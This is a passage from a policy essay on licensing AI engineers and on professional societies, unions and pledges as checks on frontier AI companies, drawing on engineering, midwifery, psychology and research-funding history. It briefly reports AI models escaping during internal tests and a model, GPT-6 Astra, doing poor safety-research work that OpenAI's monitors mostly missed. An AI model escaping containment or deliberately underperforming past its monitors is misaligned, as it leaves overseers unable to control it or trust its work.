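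ASME's argument is weaker for AI, because a company whose model helps someone attack a hospital may never pay for the damage, whereas a company that sells faulty pumps will face complaints from its customers and insurer. Nearly all engineers at frontier AI companies work on their company's own products, so an AI licence with the usual exemption would cover almost none of the people Sharma wants to reach. Employers would probably fight hard to include the exemption.

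The Texas law lets the engineering board require a licensed engineer's seal on particular manufactured products if this is necessary for public safety. As a compromise, a legislature could copy that clause and apply it only to the most capable models, leaving other software exempt.

### Does licensing improve quality?

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. American states and cities began requiring midwives to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effect of these laws by comparing changes in deaths in childbirth between places that adopted a law and places that had not yet done so.

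Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. At 600 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, a typical American rate in the 1910s and 1920s, that would be about 42 to 48 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger, because doctors delivered many of the babies. If midwives delivered a third of the babies, and their patients faced the same risk as other mothers, deaths among those patients would have fallen by 21 to 24 percent.

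Comparing places in this way rules out causes that affected the whole country at once, such as a new drug, but it is less able to rule out the effects of other local reforms. If a city licensed midwives and opened clinics for pregnant women in the same year, the clinics could have caused some of the improvement.

Anderson and colleagues describe their estimates as the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health. Most other research is less favourable. A 2015 literature review by the US Treasury, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Department of Labor found that stricter licensing came with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. Quality is harder to measure than price, so the studies may have missed some improvements, but people proposing a new licence can't assume that they did.

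The effect also depends on what the licence replaces. Kiser (2024) studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began licensing midwives who are not nurses, with little sign of change in the health of mothers or babies. Licensing gave mothers more choice here, but a law that bans unlicensed work usually reduces customers' choice.

Licensing seems to have had little effect on engineers' pay. Engineers earned about 2 percent more in the states with the strictest rules, but the difference fell to under 1 percent, and could easily have been chance, after Hur and colleagues adjusted for the engineers' education and experience and for other differences between states. They think this is because licensed engineers compete with so many unlicensed ones. The exemption thus keeps the cost of licensing down, but it also means that an employer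 can usually do without a licensed engineer who objects.

Sharma accepts that some licences are hard to justify. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But Sharma notes that even severe critics concede that licensing can be worthwhile where customers can't judge the quality of a service, and few people can judge the quality of an AI model.

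The midwifery study is still an imperfect guide to AI. Licensing laws could improve midwives' work by excluding the untrained and teaching the rest basic hygiene. Engineers at frontier AI companies are already highly trained, so an exam would exclude few of them. The main benefit would have to come from engineers refusing unsafe orders, and the study can't show whether a licence helps with that, because most midwives worked for themselves.

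### Four hard cases

#### A team of 500

Sharma would hold whoever gives a product final approval responsible for all of it. The rule comes from the 1981 collapse of walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible for their own part of the design, but the American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held that the engineer who sealed the design was responsible for every part.

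Having one person sign off on a project makes it clear whom to blame, but that person can't check everything that 500 people do. If each of them makes one decision a day that affects safety, a six-month project produces about 62,500 such decisions. Checking each for five minutes would take a full-time engineer more than two and a half years. The signatory would have to rely on other people's checks, so the standard would need to specify which checks are enough.

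An employer could also look for a more compliant engineer to sign. If a company has 20 licensed engineers, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing to approve an unsafe model, there is still an 88 percent chance that at least one would sign. If the fear of losing their licence raised each engineer's chance of refusing to 99 percent, that chance would fall to 18 percent. A regulator could reduce it further by requiring the company to name one signatory at the start and report any refusal.

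#### A researcher abroad

A researcher in another country needs no American licence to train a model or publish a method. American law could still require a licensed engineer to approve the model before anyone sells it in the United States. The engineer would need access to the foreign developer's training data and test results, and would have to refuse approval if the developer kept them secret. This requirement would work for a company that wants American customers, but it would not affect a model that its maker uses abroad or one that people can download free of charge.

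#### Open-weight models

Sharma would not require licences for academic research or open-source work, comparing them to medical research, which is not the practice of medicine. But Sharma also imagines the profession banning the release of highly capable open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter because the numbers produced by training are published. Meta could not then order its engineers to release one. Because open-source work would need no licence, the ban would apply to a company's employees but not to a volunteer who publishes a similar model. This gap matters less while only large companies can afford to train the most capable models.

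Licensing engineers cannot reverse a model's public release. NiFhaolain and colleagues want an AI architect to oversee every substantive change to a model, so an architect could still refuse to let a hospital use an altered copy. But someone who alters the model to commit fraud would not seek an architect's approval.

The exception for research could also exempt some of the most dangerous work. The models that escaped in 2026 did so during internal tests. A licensing board would have to decide whether testing an unreleased model counts as research or product development. If it counts as research, engineers would not need a licence at the stage when these accidents happened.

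#### Code written mostly by AI

An AI agent can't hold a licence or be deterred by the threat of losing one. Texas engineering law might offer a model, since it doesn't require a licence for an engineer's subordinates who are not in charge of the design. A legislature could treat AI agents the same way and hold a licensed engineer responsible for what they produce. The licensing exam would then have to test whether candidates can direct agents and check their work, more than whether they can write code.

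But agents produce code much faster than a person can read it, which makes the problem of the 500-person team worse. Even careful reading might not be enough. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, so a competent engineer could approve such work in good faith. Under the malpractice rule that Sharma favours, the engineer would probably not be liable if most colleagues would have missed the problem too. Someone harmed by the product would then have to sue the company, and Sharma thinks such lawsuits have worked badly against technology firms.

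### Is it feasible?

In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier sees the appeal of licensing but says "it never seemed feasible", and he is not sure that it is now. He gave no reasons, but readers of the post argued that the field moves too fast for fixed standards, that developers can work in secret or abroad, and that established engineers would use licences to keep newcomers out.

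Sharma answers the objection about speed fairly well. A professional body can change its guidelines faster than a legislature can change a law, and a malpractice court accepts a minority method if responsible experts support it. Engineers could therefore try new approaches without breaking the rules. But this depends on the board keeping its guidelines up to date, and many American medical boards lack the staff even to investigate complaints properly.

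To reduce the risk that the licensing board keeps newcomers out, Sharma suggests giving it equal numbers of practising and non-practising AI engineers. Sharma also wants the government to fund the board well and make its disciplinary process transparent. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce the standards, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accountants. The FTC could also use antitrust law against a board that protected its own members. Sharma argues that licensing individuals would hurt competition less than licensing companies, because engineers could take their licences to a start-up.

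Other critics say that boards and executives make the important decisions, so licensing engineers targets the wrong people. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, replies that hospital managers set the budget but can't impose cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice. That comparison depends on professional standards, and AI engineers have no agreed minimum for testing comparable to a doctor's rough sense of how many patients is too many.

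The objection about work abroad or in secret is harder to answer, because a licence controls only people who want to work openly in a particular market. It is better suited to preventing careless products, such as the untested medical AI tools that hospitals adopted during the Covid-19 pandemic, than to preventing deliberate misuse or a race between countries.

Protecting a title has not been enough in Canada. NiFhaolain and colleagues report that every province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but regulators have struggled to distinguish software engineering from ordinary software development. Requiring a licensed engineer's signature on specified systems avoids some of this difficulty, because the law has to define which systems are covered rather than classify everyone who works on them.

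NiFhaolain and colleagues would begin with government contracts. If governments bought only AI systems signed off by an architect, companies would need architects, and engineers would have a reason to qualify. The American software exam never had that demand. NiFhaolain and colleagues also suggest testing whether projects with an architect lead to fewer violations of people's rights than projects without one. Companies that choose to use an architect may already be more careful, so a government could make the comparison fairer by randomly choosing which of its departments require an architect first.

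## Independence from employers, governments and members' own interests

An AI architect who refuses to approve a model needs support from people the company can't fire. A professional society could provide it, but most of its members would work for a few companies, some would work on government contracts, and nearly all would gain from more demand for their skills. Because a society could pass one test of independence and fail another, it should be judged separately on whether it can act against its members' employers, refuse a government client, and give up a rule that benefits its own members.

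### The BART engineers

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) is a commuter railway around San Francisco with automatic train control. During construction, three engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, came to believe that contractors were doing poor work on the control system. Their managers told them not to make trouble. In November 1971 they took their evidence in confidence to a member of BART's board, who raised it at a meeting, but a large majority of the board rejected their concerns. Friedlander reports Hjortsvang's account that BART's general manager dismissed all three on 2 March 1972 and accused them of disloyalty.

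On 2 October, three weeks after BART opened to passengers, a short circuit made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train crashed at Fremont station and injured a few people. A committee of distinguished engineers, working for the state senate, later confirmed that the design of the control system was substandard.

Bruder had first asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help. Members of its local chapter checked the engineers' claims and largely agreed with them, and the society sent the state senate a critical report. Some of the society's officers then accused the chapter of breaking the code of ethics, which had a clause against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But by the end of 1972 the society had dropped out of the dispute, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the companies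 building BART, according to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a much larger society, went further but acted slowly. One of its committees publicised the dismissals in September 1973 and asked the institute's board to intervene in March 1974. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit against BART. Its lawyers argued that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term protecting good-faith efforts to keep the public safe, so an employer who dismisses someone for such an effort breaks the contract. They did not take the engineers' side on the facts of the case.

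The engineers had sued for $885,000. Shortly after the IEEE filed its brief, they settled for a reported $75,000. Their lawyer had reportedly warned them that they might lose because they had at first denied to their managers that they were the board member's source. The brief may have improved the offer, but nobody can tell by how much. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the brief's argument, though Unger reports that lawyers have used it in later cases. By the time they settled, the engineers had spent between one and two years rebuilding their careers.

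In 1978 the IEEE created a procedure that let members ask its conduct committee for help if their employers had punished them for following its code of ethics. An early case involved Virginia Edgerton, whom New York City had dismissed after she warned that adding a second system to the computer that dispatched police cars could slow it down. The IEEE found in her favour, but again only after the dismissal. In 1996 its ethics committee opened a hotline for engineers with ethical problems at work. The institute's leaders suspended the hotline within about a year and later barred the committee from advising individuals.

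The IEEE therefore showed that a society can publicly oppose an employer, but it never did so reliably, and its help came slowly. An AI society could do better at modest cost by keeping lawyers on call and a legal fund, so that a dismissed member gets help within days instead of three years. It should also check that its code has no clause like the one California's officers used against their colleagues.

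### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government authorised harsh interrogation methods, including sleep deprivation and forced "stress positions", and psychologists advised some of the interrogators. In 2005 the American Psychological Association appointed a task force to decide what psychologists in that role could ethically do. The task force met for three days and produced 12 guidelines, which the association's board adopted within a week under an emergency procedure.

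Critics accused the American Psychological Association (APA) of working for the government, and in November 2014 it hired a law firm to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people for *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), known as the Hoffman report. The report concluded that APA officials, led by the ethics director, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's ethics guidelines on interrogations no stricter than the department's own.

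The collusion began with the choice of task force members. Defense Department psychologists outnumbered the other voting members. A senior association official who took part in the selection and the meeting was married to a psychologist supporting interrogations at the Guantánamo Bay prison, and nobody disclosed this.

The officials then kept the wording vague. The guidelines forbade psychologists to take part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but the association knew that the government had defined torture very narrowly and described its treatment of prisoners as humane. Some members from outside the military wanted to use definitions from the Geneva Conventions, and the others refused. An earlier draft would have restricted techniques that deliberately caused psychological distress, though with a big loophole. A Defense Department official on the task force replaced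 that passage by hand with one without the restriction.

For the next three years, the ethics director regularly cleared the association's statements with a senior army psychologist. The two also worked together to defeat resolutions from the association's elected council that would have banned psychologists from these interrogations.

The Defense Department could influence the association without bribery because it was one of the largest employers of psychologists, gave them many millions of dollars in grants and contracts, and was about to decide how large a role psychologists would have in interrogations compared with psychiatrists. Hoffman and colleagues found that the association's officials mainly wanted to please the department, and also wanted good publicity and room for the profession to grow. They found little evidence that anyone had seriously discussed which position was ethically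 right.

The investigators couldn't compel anyone to testify and had no access to classified material. They found no evidence that association officials knew of the harsh interrogation programme, although the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. Pharmacy Times reported that a member of the association's committee overseeing the review accepted the finding of collusion. Several psychologists criticised in the report rejected it and sued for defamation.

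Other medical societies took a stricter line. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Defense Department then chose to use psychologists instead. Ana faces the same problem if she refuses to build the biased hiring tool and Ben builds it, except that here one profession replaced another. In August 2015 the psychologists' council voted 157 to 1 to keep members out of national security interrogations, and within months the military had sharply reduced psychologists' work with prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. A clear rule can evidently affect a powerful client, although this one came years after the worst abuses.

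A client could get around a rule on military uses of AI in the same way, because a ban on "unsafe" or "uncontrolled" weapons means little if the client decides what those words cover. A society could define the terms itself, let officials from the client give evidence but not vote, and publish its correspondence with them.

### When a safety rule also pays

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) banned its members from competitive bidding. They could not let a client compare prices in any form before choosing an engineer. The society defended the ban as a safety measure and said that a cheap design could make a structure more expensive to build, but the ban also spared members from competing on price.

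The government sued in 1972. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the safety defence without deciding whether bidding made structures less safe. Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, that competition serves the public, and competitors could not agree to make an exception. The majority called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

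The ban was also much broader than the danger justified. It applied to simple projects as well as complicated ones, and to experienced clients as well as those who might not recognise a reckless bid. A rule that applies wherever members could lose money, even when there is little risk to anyone, looks more like protection for members than for the public.

Besides restricting what the society could enforce, the courts forbade it to adopt any official opinion, policy statement or guideline implying that competitive bidding is unethical. Chief Justice Burger dissented from this part of the ruling (Vile, 2009, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*), but the majority thought it a reasonable way to undo an illegal agreement.

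The society's remaining options were to ask the court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, or to persuade legislators to restrict bidding. Congress had already restricted bidding for federal engineering contracts in the Brooks Act of 1972 (ASCE, 2007). According to NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), the Supreme Court relied on the case again in 2021 and repeated that exceptions to the Sherman Act should come from Congress.

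In the Hydrolevel dispute over boiler parts, one company used a society's committee against a competitor. Here the whole membership stood to gain, so stricter conflict-of-interest rules for committees would not have helped. An AI society would face the same temptation if it proposed requiring one of its certified members to approve every release. The proposal might be sound, but the society's endorsement would be weak evidence of that. Outsiders could ask whether the society would still support the rule if non-members could give the approval.

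### Could a society ask members to stop?

The 1978 ruling suggests that a society might violate antitrust law by asking its members to refuse or slow certain work, even if its aim were more obviously public-spirited than the engineers' was.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a coordinated pause is legally risky for companies. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it, and a coordinated pause could count as one. The risk is low if each company decides for itself to pause, perhaps because the public demands it, and high if all of them sign a formal agreement. It is intermediate if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers the pauses. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that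 an agreement exists.

Antitrust law treats employees differently from companies. In the United States, it exempts much of what unions do over pay and working conditions, but it doesn't exempt professionals who sell their services independently. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against trial lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to defend poor clients until the city raised the lawyers' fees. The Court had ruled in 1982 that a civil rights boycott of local shops in Mississippi was protected, but it distinguished the lawyers' boycott partly because they stood to profit. AI developers who refuse dangerous work usually lose money, so they have a better argument than the lawyers had, though it would be weaker if they owned shares in a company that gained from a competitor's delay.

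No court has settled how these cases apply to AI developers. A cautious society might rank its options roughly as follows.

| What the society does | Likely antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Publishes evidence that a kind of work is dangerous | Low |
| Asks legislators to restrict the work | Low, because the law protects appeals to government |
| Urges members to decide for themselves whether to refuse | Fairly low, unless it organises a joint refusal |
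| Expels members who do the work | Higher, especially if employers require membership |
| Helps competing companies agree when to stop | Highest |

Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter cooperation that a court would have allowed. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down. Regulators can give an opinion in advance, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger, since companies obeying a law are not conspiring. A society could work out those levels and propose them to legislators, the kind of route the Court left open to the engineers.

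### The letter and the resignations of 2026

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is the best recent evidence of what AI company employees are willing to do collectively. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison. But the signatories wanted tools for later use and did not yet ask any company to slow down.

The letter is a poor test of independence from employers because employees who signed it were mostly agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

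Even so, few employees signed. thezvi quotes a count from the first evening that compared the signatures with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signatories | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages understate the signatories' importance, because many were senior and some of the employees do jobs unrelated to research.

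The letter's wording was a compromise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it understated the danger by saying only that society "may need" to buy time. thezvi also would have preferred stronger language but thought it would have deterred too many signatories. A professional society would face this choice with every statement it issued, and members who feared for their jobs would usually prefer the milder version.

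Some employees have sacrificed more by resigning. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned publicly. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, while Sharma wrote more generally about how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected competition to force companies to cut corners.

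Coxon's resignation had an effect that the letter did not. His post announcing it got over 115 million views within days, and staff at several companies began urging their executives to pause. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. But Anthropic had been asking for the option of a coordinated pause since June, and Altman had talked publicly about slowing down in July, so the resignation probably affected the timing of the executives' statements more than it changed their opinions.

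Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that he wants to inform the public from outside because a company could lose control of its systems without anyone else finding out.

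In October, Yoshua Bengio addressed *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admits that for years he believed whatever allowed him to continue his own research. This is a good argument for leaving, because salary and friendships can distort an employee's judgement without any pressure from a manager. Someone who has left can also speak more freely and no longer contributes to the AI race.

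Resigning also has drawbacks. A safety researcher who leaves can no longer stop a bad test, and the company may hire someone less careful. If only the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less likely to object. A researcher can also resign from a company only once. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning while keeping his job, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Leaving probably makes most sense for people whose work mainly makes models more capable, and least for those with real authority to stop a release.

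If a society excluded people who work at frontier companies, it would lose most of those who understand the newest models. If they dominated it, their employers and their shares would influence its decisions. It could admit everyone but reserve a majority of seats on its governing board for people with no financial stake in a frontier company, not even shares from an earlier job. Coxon, for example, still owned shares in OpenAI after he gave up his chance of getting any in Anthropic.

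### Union, society or pledge?

Unlike a professional society, a union can make an employer negotiate. It could win a contract that allows dismissal only for good cause, with an independent arbitrator to hear disputes. Under such a contract, the BART engineers could have challenged their dismissals without waiting years for a lawsuit. American law also protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven machinists whose employer had dismissed them for walking out of a freezing workshop.

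American employers have to bargain with a union over pay, hours and working conditions, but usually not over which products to build. The law's protections also exclude supervisors, which could rule out many of the researchers who lead teams. Employers can permanently replace people who strike for better terms. The Google DeepMind staff in Britain who decided in May to unionise may not be protected if they strike over a military contract, since British law generally protects strikes only over employment matters. A union also has to look after its members' jobs, which a long pause in AI development would threaten.

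*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge that would avoid formal bargaining. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier company made the same promise. They could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out or insisting on doing only safety work. A website would verify who they were, keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, and publish the number of signatures from each company without naming the company. Unlike an ordinary open letter, even a pledge that never took effect would show how many people were willing to risk something.

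The proposal's weakness is its condition that every company must take part. It lists seven companies, two of them Chinese. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of reaching the required number, the chance of all seven doing so would be 21 percent (0.8⁷). Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise it to 33 percent, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign because Chinese developers would carry on. In practice the chances are linked, since many signatures at one company would encourage people at others. Still, xAI's staff were absent from *Pacing the Frontier*, which required a much smaller commitment.

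Secrecy is difficult too. The organisers would need to confirm, without alerting the employer, that each person works at a frontier company, and the proposal offers no safe way to do it. Foreign researchers would take an extra risk, because someone on an American H-1B visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

Another version would have employees promise to resign if their own company crossed a specified line. This would not require cooperation between competitors' staff, but the line would be hard to draw. If the line is too strict, nobody will believe that employees would give up millions of dollars in shares over a minor breach. If it is too lax, the company may cross it only when resignations can no longer help. Managers could also look for ways to do something dangerous without technically crossing the line.

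| | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional society | It can include academics, managers and people in other countries, and has the expertise to say what is unsafe | It can't make an employer listen |
| Union | It can negotiate protection from dismissal and call a strike | Its legal powers mostly concern pay and conditions, not what a company builds |
| Conditional pledge | Nobody has to stop work alone | It may never reach the required numbers, and one leak could expose everyone |

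Unlike the other two, a society could have its members define the breach that triggers a pledge and a panel with no shares in the companies decide whether one has occurred. A union could separately negotiate a clause protecting anyone who reports a breach. The society would need legal advice before organising a stoppage itself, but it could publish, at little risk, a technical judgement that a model has escaped its test environment or that a company has skipped a promised test. Such a judgement would give employees a common reason to act.

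## Lobbying for research funding

A professional society could also use its standing to ask governments and philanthropists to fund research that companies neglect. It might seek more money for AI research as a whole, a larger share of that money for safety, or more money for its own members.

A society could announce a doubling of safety funding in three very different situations. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on AI research, including $50 million on safety. If the whole budget doubles, safety gets $100 million, but other AI research grows from $950 million to $1.9 billion, and some of that research will create new dangers. If safety's share rises from 5 to 10 percent of an unchanged budget, safety also gets $100 million, and other research loses $50 million. If existing safety labs receive twice as much for the same projects, the safety budget doubles but no additional research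 is done. A larger share does the most to help safety research catch up, but it is the hardest to lobby for because it takes money from other computer scientists.

Governments underfund safety research for largely the same reason companies do: a country that pays for a better way to control AI systems can't keep the benefit to itself. Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that he sees a large role for philanthropy in funding such public goods before governments are ready to regulate.

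Lobbying for safety research is itself a public good. Nearly everyone would gain from safer AI, but few people would gain enough personally to spend a week lobbying legislators for it. Researchers who hope for grants are an exception, so the people most likely to lobby for safety research have a financial interest in it, however sincere they are.

### What disease advocates achieved

The most detailed evidence on lobbying for research funding comes from medicine. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*, she combined data on federal research spending for each disease with tax data on disease charities, records of advocates' testimony to Congress and death counts. The number of large charities doing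 this kind of advocacy grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

For every extra $1,000 that advocates spent on lobbying, their disease received on average $25,000 more in research money the following year. The patient group #MEAction quoted this figure in *Research*, a 2018 appeal for donations. One supporter hoped that matching funds would triple a donation and that lobbying would then multiply the result by 25. But the estimate applies to money spent on lobbying, and charities spend donations on many other things. Another reader noted that federal funding for their disease had just fallen.

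The estimate also doesn't show that lobbying caused the increases, because a promising discovery could attract both grants and lobbyists. The journalist Virginia Hughes, quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013), noted that cause and effect were impossible to separate.

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat's study of 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, found a more modest effect. Lobbying led members of Congress to add passages to their reports on spending bills urging the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to support particular diseases. The NIH responded by inviting proposals on those diseases, but its ordinary grants, for projects that scientists propose themselves, didn't change. Lobbying and these requests affected about 3 to 15 percent of the agency's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New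 Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*.

Hegde and Sampat also found that lobbying was more likely to be associated with a change in funding where the science was promising. Lobbyists may therefore have given officials useful information rather than simply swaying their decisions.

These gains didn't necessarily take money from other diseases. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) describes a largely zero-sum contest, in which diseases that mainly affect women or Black Americans lost the most, with breast cancer a notable exception. But Best's earlier dissertation on the same 53 diseases, *Illnesses as Interests*, found that one disease's gains spilled over to others. Both can be true when total funding is growing, because a disease can receive more money but a smaller share of the total.

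Advocacy also changed who policymakers thought research funding was for. They had mostly seen it as support for the scientists with the best proposals, for everyone's benefit, but came to see patients with particular diseases as its beneficiaries. In 1984 the breast cancer advocate Rose Kushner complained that the NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. Advocates began to compare "dollars per death", and funding came to follow mortality more closely, although NIH officials preferred to decide on scientific grounds. Diseases that people blamed on the patient, such as lung and liver cancer, gained less funding than their death tolls would predict.

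A legislator who allocated research money by number of deaths would give none to research on AI catastrophes, because nobody has died in one. Pancreatic cancer had a milder version of this problem. *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics* (Hughes, 2013) reports that when Representative Anna Eshoo asked a friend with the disease why she had never heard from other patients, he answered, "because they're dead."

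Eshoo later sponsored a bill to spend $888 million over five years on pancreatic cancer alone. Scientists objected that Congress was overriding the NIH's judgement and that the disease was unusually hard to study. Her allies removed the fixed sums and widened the bill to cover other hard-to-treat cancers, and it became law. AI researchers in other fields would probably raise similar objections to a fixed share of funding for safety, and a society might have to accept a similar compromise.

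### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*. Biomedical societies had campaigned for this, and a separate campaign sought more money for all of science. *Science's Growing Political Strength*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by two leaders of the wider campaign, D. Allan Bromley and Michael Lubell, describes how that campaign worked.

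By 1996 a leading scientific association had projected that federal science spending would fall by 25 to 30 percent in real terms by 2000. The American Physical Society responded by organising six societies to ask for a 7 percent increase across all fields. Within the year their coalition had grown to 110 societies. They wrote letters, visited legislators and supported bills to double research spending. The bills didn't become law, but they gave the societies something to cite when Congress considered cuts.

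| Budget increase | NIH | National Science Foundation | Energy Department science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14.1% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| 2000 | 14.1% | 8.4% | −0.3% |
| 2001 | 14.4% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| 2002 | 15.8% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| 2003 | 15.3% | 11.3% | 0% |
| All five years | 99% | 64% | 24% |

Energy Department funding grew the least, although the department pays for much of American physics and physicists had started the wider campaign. Medical research had additional lobbyists, but it was also an easier cause because few legislators wanted to vote against curing diseases. White House advisers expected Congress to keep raising the NIH's budget without pressure from the president. The government also ran a surplus for much of this period. The societies probably increased funding, but it is hard to credit them with most of the doubling.

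Then the growth stopped. According to *Funding 2004* (Agres, 2003), the White House proposed a 2 percent increase for the next year in early 2003, while the biologists' federation FASEB wanted 10 percent. Research costs were rising by almost 4 percent a year, so the proposed increase was in practice a cut.

When a research budget stops growing, the number of new grants can fall sharply, because most of the money is already committed to earlier grants. Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 and awards four-year grants that cost 1 a year. At first it can award 25 new grants a year. If its budget grows by 15 percent a year for five years, it reaches 201, and the agency can award 66 new grants in the fifth year. If the budget then stays flat, the agency can award only 42 in the sixth year, a fall of more than a third. If the growth has also doubled the number of applicants from 100 to 200, their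 success rate is now 21 percent, down from 25 percent before the budget grew.

Something similar happened to American biologists. FASEB's scientists had argued that more money would help young researchers start their own labs. Ten years after the doubling, applicants' success rates were at historic lows and young scientists ran a smaller share of labs, according to Pacific Standard's *How We're Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*. The economist Adam Jaffe, who strongly supports more research funding, concluded that the dramatic increase had hurt scientists (*Double research funding?*). An AI safety society would do better to ask for slower, lasting growth than for the largest possible increase next year.

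### The civil engineers' report card

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) lobbies by giving the country's infrastructure a letter grade every four years. ASCE's *Making the Grade* (2025) explains the method. A committee of 52 volunteers scores each of 18 categories, such as bridges and drinking water, on eight criteria with equal weight:

- capacity
- condition
- funding
- future need
- operation and maintenance
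- public safety
- resilience
- innovation

Two of the eight criteria, funding and future need, are largely about money. If a new law raised both scores by 20 points out of 100, the category's average would rise by 5 points, even if no repairs had been made.

The society also calculates a funding gap. In 2025 it estimated that bringing every category up to a B would cost $9.1 trillion over ten years. It expected governments and companies to spend $5.4 trillion if Congress continued recent levels of funding, leaving a gap of $3.7 trillion.

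| Year | Overall grade | Funding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | D+ | about $2 trillion |
| 2021 | C− | $2.59 trillion |
| 2025 | C | $3.7 trillion |

Politicians pay attention to the report card. ASCE's *From halls of Congress to living room couches, infrastructure report card resonates* (2025) notes that President Biden signed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law eight months after the 2021 edition. But Biden had already campaigned on infrastructure, so the timing is weak evidence that the report card influenced the law.

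The evidence from the states is more specific. ASCE (2020) reports that the governor of Illinois cited ASCE's report card for the state in the introduction to a $41.5 billion building plan. In California, members rushed out a short edition before a 2018 referendum on repealing a fuel tax increase, and voters kept the increase. Rebecca Shelton, who led the Georgia edition, couldn't say that it was the reason for the state's new spending, only that people used it a lot when they wanted facts or recommendations.

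Letter grades alone were probably not enough to bring change. In 1988 a government-appointed council gave American public works a C, with little effect. The American Society of Civil Engineers revived the grades ten years later, and President Clinton drew attention to the first edition because its F for schools supported a policy he already wanted. The society kept issuing new editions, and its members in every state explained the grades to their representatives.

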